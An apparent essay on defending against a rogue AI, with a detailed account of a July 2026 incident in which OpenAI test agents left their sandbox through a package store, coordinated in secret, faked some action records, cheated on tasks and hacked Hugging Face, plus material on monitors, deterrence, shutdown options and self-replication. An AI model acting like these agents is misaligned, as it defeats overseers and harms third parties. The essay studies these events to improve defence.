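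This is far from persuading a country to surrender. If a lasting two-point shift in opinion meant a two-point shift in votes, and an AI talked to one voter in ten, the result would move by 0.2 points, enough to swing only a very close election. The participants had also agreed to chat and were paid for it, whereas most people can ignore a message from a stranger. Repeated conversations might have a larger or longer-lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

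A system planning an attack might need only a few helpers, such as a technician or a guard. How persuadable people are on average matters less here, because the system can keep asking until somebody agrees, but each request might be reported. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the request, the system has only a one in six chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. It can improve those odds only by becoming more persuasive or better at choosing whom to ask, not by asking more people.

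Buterin suggests giving people their own AI advisers, which would run on their devices and be loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst that was only slightly less capable. Buterin gives the early example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting such tools to everyone would be difficult, but he thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and programmers had them.

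The experiments give this idea some indirect support. If AI wins by making more claims than a person can check, an adviser that checks 37 claims in a few seconds should remove much of the AI's advantage. But none of the participants had such an adviser, so this remains a guess.

The adviser also has to serve its users' interests. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, and an adviser's maker would have similar power over its users. If the twentieth developer sold the best adviser, officials might be relying on its system. Using several advisers from different companies would be safer, as long as they did not share a flaw.

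### Every route and every step

In the Wiblin interview, Buterin says that it isn't fatal if one field favors attack, because fields that favor defense can compensate. He says that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear physical warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. A commenter replied that strong computer security does not seem to make up for weak defenses against disease, and that nuclear weapons have made physical warfare hugely favor attack.

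Arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose an attacker can choose between hacking, disease, physical force and persuasion, and the defenders have an independent 90% chance of blocking each. They would block all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If their chance of stopping a disease were only 50%, they would lose half the time even with perfect defenses against the other three.

But any attack on all of humanity has many steps, and the attacker has to complete every one. The system might have to escape notice, get money, find helpers, make a weapon, spread it widely and deal with the survivors. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system would have to combine several abilities in sequence, over a long period and in the real world, to escape human control. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this, but noted that the relevant abilities were improving.

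The table combines the two arguments. It assumes four separate routes with six steps each, and that all the chances are independent.

| Chance that each step succeeds | One route succeeds | At least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 95% |
| 80% | 26% | 70% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6% |

People who count routes and people who count steps can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both do the arithmetic correctly. The result depends most on how reliably the attacker completes each step. A system far more capable than its opponents would be near the top of the table, and one about as capable might be near the bottom.

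The chances are not really independent, because a system clever enough to get through one step is more likely to get through the next. Multiplying them together therefore underestimates the attacker's chance of success. The system may also be able to retry a failed step, unless the failure reveals it. But the routes may share steps. If all four require the system to get money and computers without anyone noticing, and defenders prevent that 90% of the time, its overall chance of success can't exceed 10%.

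Steps shared by different kinds of attack are the best reason to think that strong defenses in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Computer security helps against a biological attack if the attacker has to hack something to get the disease, but not if it can find a willing biologist. Defenders gain the most by protecting whatever every kind of attack depends on, which probably includes computing power, money and human helpers.

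To kill nearly everyone, an attacker must also succeed almost everywhere. If twenty well-prepared groups of survivors each had an independent 5% chance of holding out, at least one would do so 64% of the time. But if they all relied on the same air filter and the attacker found a way around it, they would all fail. Countries therefore have a reason to prepare in different ways. Such preparation offers less protection against disempowerment, because an attacker that controls the main governments and armies may not care about a few survivors on an island.

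### Whether likely failure would deter an AI

Buterin hopes that an AI system in a comfortable position would not risk an attack that might partly fail. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives a way to make this idea more exact. He uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources, and fighting gives each a chance of winning the whole pot but destroys part of it. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *d* is the share that the war destroys, war is worth this much to the AI:

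p × (1 − d)

Suppose a system controls 40% of the world's resources, and a war would destroy 20% of them and leave the rest to the winner. With a 60% chance of winning, the system can expect 48% from a war (0.6 × 0.8), so it attacks. If air filters and secure computers cut its chance of winning to 30%, it can expect only 24%, so it is better off keeping what it has, even though the defenses would still fail three times in ten.

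A system that controls 1% of resources would attack if it had more than a 1.25% chance of winning. Deterrence therefore does little against a system that has just escaped, although such a system is also the least likely to win.

Because war destroys resources, some division of them would leave both sides better off than fighting. Goldstein thinks people and AI systems might fight anyway, and his first reason is that they might disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, an AI that puts its chance of winning at 60% wants at least 48% of them, and people who put theirs at 80% want at least 64%. No deal can satisfy both, because those shares add up to 112%. Such disagreements are likely because people and AI have never fought a war, and benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory. titotal's overconfident schemers are an example of AIs that misjudge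 their chances. Good defenses won't deter a system that underestimates them, though they may still defeat it.

Another reason is that AI systems keep getting stronger. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of winning this year and will have a 60% chance next year. People can expect 64% of the resources if they fight now. Next year, they could get at most 52% from any deal the AI preferred to war. They may therefore attack first, and the AI may attack even sooner because it expects this. The most obvious demand for the restrained actors to make is an off switch, but the AI has little reason to accept one because doing so would make it much weaker.

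Goldstein assumes that the AI is roughly as powerful as humanity. He doesn't apply the model to a far stronger AI, which would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. He and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right about the different systems they have in mind.

Carlsmith also raises the problem that an AI system may have no "return address". Nuclear deterrence works between countries because each knows where the other's cities are. An AI system might have copies in many countries, or people might not know which system had attacked them. Bombing the data centers it used could also hurt their owners more than the system.

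This objection applies to threats of punishment, but not to air filters, which make an attack fail whoever and wherever the attacker is. The twentieth developer is also easier to threaten than its system, since a company has offices and a country has territory, but threatening the developer helps only while it still controls the system.

Deterring biological attacks is hard even when the attackers are human. According to National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, such attacks are becoming harder to deter, and the United States has no comprehensive strategy for deterring them. Governments trying to deter AI from biological attacks would be using a kind of deterrence they have not yet worked out for people.

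If a war started, the lack of common ground might make it worse. Human enemies sometimes keep a war limited by sparing cities or stopping at a border, because each side has cities and borders of its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Biological weapons may not affect AI systems, so they would have less reason to agree to a ban.

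Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI systems' abilities better, capping how fast those abilities grow, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions. Territory would give a system a known location and assets it could lose. But it would also give a misaligned system somewhere to build power stations and factories, which would end the dependence on people that now makes an attack so dangerous for it.

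## Detecting and containing a system that is already loose

Once an unrestricted system is running where its developer can't or won't control it, the restrained actors have to notice it, confirm what it is, stop it, find any surviving copies and repair the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists much the same steps, which match the procedure computer security teams already follow after an intrusion. Defenders have to detect, verify and contain the system within *T*, the time in the earlier formula before the attacker becomes too strong to stop.

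The most closely documented real example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The July attack

OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack software. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. It had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

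According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could all reach an internal store of software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. They recognized that the attack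 was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their fellow agents cheat. At least one agent refused because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious, according to a passage quoted on the investigation's LessWrong page.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they did all this to find out how it worked, not to take over anything. OpenAI used no such check. The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the message board and could have submitted those for full marks.

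OpenAI found that, along the way, they had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

### Noticing the attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts. The agents first extracted internal data early on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face locked them out on Monday, July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last of which came about 58 hours after that first extraction. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the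 weekend delayed its response.

OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening, although the agents were running on its own computers.

| What the agents did | Began | First sign people had | First effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through the package store | May 26 | About May 26 | July 5–6 |
| Took administrator control of the store | June 26 | June 27 | July 5 |
| Reached the internet again | July 8 | July 19 | July 19–20 |
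| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | About July 13 | July 13, by Hugging Face |
| Took control of machines in OpenAI's research network | July 19 | July 19 | July 19 |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June, a day after the agents took control of the store. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered the takeover on July 5, after the agents crashed the store with too much traffic. It fixed the flaw and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

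Better alarms alone would not have solved this. One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. In June, OpenAI's staff caught something comparable to Carlsmith's Bitcoin example and let it run, although the laboratory in that example shut its system down.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

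The claim about the monitor comes from OpenAI itself and was made with hindsight. The method also relies on models reasoning openly. These agents discussed deception explicitly in their written reasoning, even though they were trying to falsify other records. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these fakes were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed better ones. A system trying to hide from people would have more reason to disguise its reasoning as well.

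If the twentieth developer runs no monitor, or ignores the one it has, outsiders will have to notice its system. The first may be a victim, a cloud company or a bank that spots strange payments. Any of them could act within hours against the activity they see on their own machines, but they would have much more trouble finding out where the attack came from.

### Finding out whose system it was

When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it still did not know which model had attacked it. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

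On July 20, while investigating a separate alarm, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled two because of the attack, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

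Attribution therefore came nine days after the break-in, and the developer's public disclosure came a day later. Both companies wanted to solve the problem and were willing to compare evidence. A reckless developer might never make that call, and a government can only demand a company's records once it knows which company to ask.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI to help with the investigation. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Open-weight models can therefore help defenders in an emergency when safeguards block commercial ones, though they also make an unrestricted deployment more likely. Hugging Face advises other organizations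 to have a capable model of their own ready before they need it.

Wijk and colleagues had a different problem with their AI help. There was too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They never caught it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. Defenders in a real emergency would have less time and more at stake. If they couldn't trust their AI systems, they would have to choose between a slow investigation and an unreliable one.

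### What ended it

The attack lost much of its force before anyone deliberately cut it off. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the agents' runs, but do not identify it. The remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code early the next day.

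Hugging Face then canceled the stolen passwords and keys, and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's computer they had been using as a base. Some of the remaining agents took this for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back, whereas a system trying to survive would presumably have tried something else.

OpenAI was slower to shut down its own tests. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool.

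By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that every system running that family of research models was shut down. On July 29 they found one more version and shut it down too. Finding all the running versions had taken ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI had built the model and controlled the computers it ran on.

### How far the July attack is a guide

The events of July support both those who expect the restrained actors to win and those who expect them to lose. A single company, using its own AI tools, drove out a large group of coordinated agents in under three days. But the developer took more than a week to realize its agents were loose, and a lucky interruption helped stop them. A system that was trying to take power would also differ from these agents in several important ways.

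The agents were not trying to survive, and some even sabotaged their own tasks to gather information for the others. Although they stole passwords, data and source code, OpenAI's report describes no agent copying its own model onto outside computers, and in the end OpenAI only had to stop running them.

The attack is therefore weak evidence about *self-replication*, which is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running. The agents showed some of the necessary skills when they got into other people's computers and moved a private 731-megabyte file from one company to another. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be nearly 1,400 times as large as that file, although someone who starts from an open-weight model would not have to steal it. The system would also have to find computers powerful enough to run the model.

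Nobody knows how many similar incidents have gone unnoticed. METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If outsiders learn of half of all such cases, the true number is about 88, and if they learn of a tenth, it is about 440. The missing cases probably include those involving the agents that were best at hiding.

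METR wants developers to track these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers run the models involved and study their training data. The Hugging Face investigators had less access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They also could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important without explanation. One commenter on the LessWrong page wanted access closer to what American air-crash investigators get. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot, but this was a personal view and not a joint finding.

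### When nobody can switch it off

Gruetzemacher plans for systems that have escaped everybody's control, and separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only when control can still be regained. Otherwise, people can only prepare beforehand, by making it harder for a system to reach that point.

He also treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash, an automatic circuit breaker like those in nuclear reactors and stock exchanges can disconnect them and let people restart them later. A system that is deliberately working against people will adapt to whatever they do, so he would respond with increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until people had confirmed that the threat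 was gone.

| Class | Measures | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, closing a single data center | The developer or the owner of the computers |
| 1 | Closing groups of data centers, cutting parts of the network, disabling robots | Cloud and network companies, and governments working together |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production over wide areas | The highest political authority |

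Everything OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July falls in Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects a big jump to the next level, because a system that has outgrown one data center will probably be in many rather than two or three.

Class 1 measures look most useful soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a capable system has become independent but has no backups and still relies on computers that people can identify. If that period lasted a week, a response as fast as Hugging Face's would fall well within it, but one as slow as OpenAI's, which came 11 days after its agents got back onto the internet, would be too late. Once the system had spread to personal laptops and phones, closing data centers would leave many of its copies running.

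Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research classify loss-of-control incidents, rather than responses to them, by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. *Deviation* covers harm too small to count as a national emergency. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation. The researchers leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so an AI takeover that left most people alive has no clear place in their scheme, although it would be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Gruetzemacher's "impossible" cases include such a takeover.

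Categories like these could help a government decide in advance how much harm a response would justify. They are harder to use in the first hours, when a small incident may look the same as the start of a large one. OpenAI's staff treated the June alert as minor, which may have seemed right given what they knew.

### Hunter AIs, internet shutdowns and electromagnetic pulses

In 2025, RAND's Vermeer analyzed three ways to stop a rogue AI system worldwide, which Gruetzemacher summarizes: releasing specialized AI against it, shutting down the internet, or setting off a nuclear explosion high above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a huge area.

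One kind of specialized AI would hunt down the rogue system and delete it. Another, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread quickly through computers and compete with the rogue system for computing resources. Vermeer is not sure that the vermin could compete well enough. Gruetzemacher thinks the hunter would probably have to be as unrestricted as its target. The restrained actors would then release a second unrestricted system, and if it shared the first one's flaws, they would have two to deal with. He would save both tools for cleaning up afterward, because neither immediately cuts off the rogue system's access to computers and electricity.

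Vermeer describes shutting down the entire internet as particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could still disrupt the system, but Gruetzemacher expects it to keep spreading wherever the network stayed up. A shutdown would also hamper defenders, who need the network to share evidence, distribute software fixes and coordinate. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the case by contacting each other.

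Gruetzemacher mentions the pulse as a possible last resort, for instance if nobody could reach the people who run the power grid. Engineers can switch a power station back on, but they would have to replace equipment that a pulse had destroyed, perhaps without working factories. A pulse would also cross borders, so a government that used one over its own territory would risk harming its neighbors.

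### Whether to cut the power

A Class 2 shutdown would itself be a disaster. Gruetzemacher says it would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He would reserve it for when human disempowerment is imminent, and he wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real. He accepts that people may be unable to reach such confidence quickly.

A rough calculation shows why he asks for so much. Assume that a shutdown would kill 100 million people, that the rogue system would otherwise kill all 8 billion, and that the shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. These numbers are invented. If the probability that the threat is real is *p*, a shutdown saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

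p × 0.5 × 8 billion > 100 million

This holds whenever *p* is above 2.5%, but no government could keep acting on such slight suspicion. At exactly 2.5%, it would carry out about forty shutdowns for each real threat. Thirty-nine would be mistakes, and together the forty would kill 4 billion people to save an expected 4 billion. Few people would obey a second shutdown order.

If stored food, medicines and backup electricity cut the deaths from a shutdown to 10 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.25%, and a mistaken shutdown does a tenth of the harm. Gruetzemacher makes this argument without the numbers. Leaders who expect to get through a shutdown are more likely to order one when they should, and a system that accounts for this has less reason to expect its plan to work. Buterin recommends largely the same preparations for villages in a nuclear war.

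Turning AI off may also become more harmful over time. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI systems more important work and wider permissions, until a misaligned system, or just a faulty one, has enough access to cause a loss of control. The more hospitals, farms and power companies depended on AI by then, the more harm turning it off would do. They recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, which would also make it easier to turn off one system without turning off the rest.

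### Surviving copies and recovery

If a copy of a stopped system survives when people restore the network, they may face the same threat again, and the system may have learned from its failure. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the restrictions ease.

The search has to be almost perfect. If there are 100 copies and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, they have a 37% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance falls to about 0.004%. If one copy survived and the number of copies could double every day, there would be over a thousand again in ten days.

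Defenders have to find copies of the model and also the keys and code it left behind, which other agents can use even if no copy of it is still running. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator control.

Leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely is one sure way to keep a system contained. People could also replace the infected computers and network equipment, which Gruetzemacher thinks would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival, because people would be very tempted to turn everything back on while the system was quiet. Recovery can begin while the system is only contained, but it will be slower and more dangerous.

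Hugging Face recovered by rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing its passwords and keys, and advising its users to replace theirs. OpenAI started rebuilding a computer cluster and removed the package store from that part of its research network. Both could buy clean hardware, hire outside experts and pay their staff as usual. After a Class 2 shutdown, engineers would have to restart power stations and food supplies first, probably using computers they weren't sure they could trust. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether governments could still function and people could still choose their own future. A quick recovery that relied on handing everything to one AI system could fail by that standard.

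### A developer or a state that refuses to help

In July the developer, OpenAI, helped the defenders by stopping its own tests, restricting access to the research model and bringing in outside investigators. The twentieth developer may instead deny that anything is wrong, or may want its system to keep running.

If that developer is a company in a country whose government has decided to act, the main problem is speed. Police can enter a data center and a power company can disconnect it, but officials first need legal authority and enough evidence to use it. In July, two cooperative companies took nine days just to establish whose agents were responsible. Governments could save time by deciding in advance who can order a shutdown, what evidence is required, and who pays if the order is mistaken.

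If the developer is abroad and its government won't help, other countries have worse options. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system that has spread worldwide will require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty, but he leaves the politics to others. Other countries could cut their network links to the uncooperative state, but this is another weakest-link problem, because nearly all of them would have to take part. It also wouldn't stop copies that had already left the country. They could bomb the data centers, as Aschenbrenner suggested for rogue AI in general, but attacking a nuclear-armed country might start a war as deadly as the shutdown it was meant to avoid.

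The uncooperative state has reason to want a rogue system stopped, since the system may threaten it as much as anyone. But it is hard to convince the state that the system is rogue, because a rival might make the same claim about a working system to slow down the state's AI program. Evidence would help, but sharing it might reveal how the rival had been spying on the state. If the system belonged to the state's military, the state might prefer to search for the problem alone and in secret, without the kind of exchange that solved the Hugging Face case.

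A country can make some preparations without anyone else's consent, much like Brooks's islander who builds a dike around his own land. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that stops robots from acting without cryptographic authorization. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around, so that regaining control would be very costly in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. He considers this politically easier than slowing AI down. These measures would protect the country's power stations and robots, but they would not protect its people from a disease that a system had made somewhere else.
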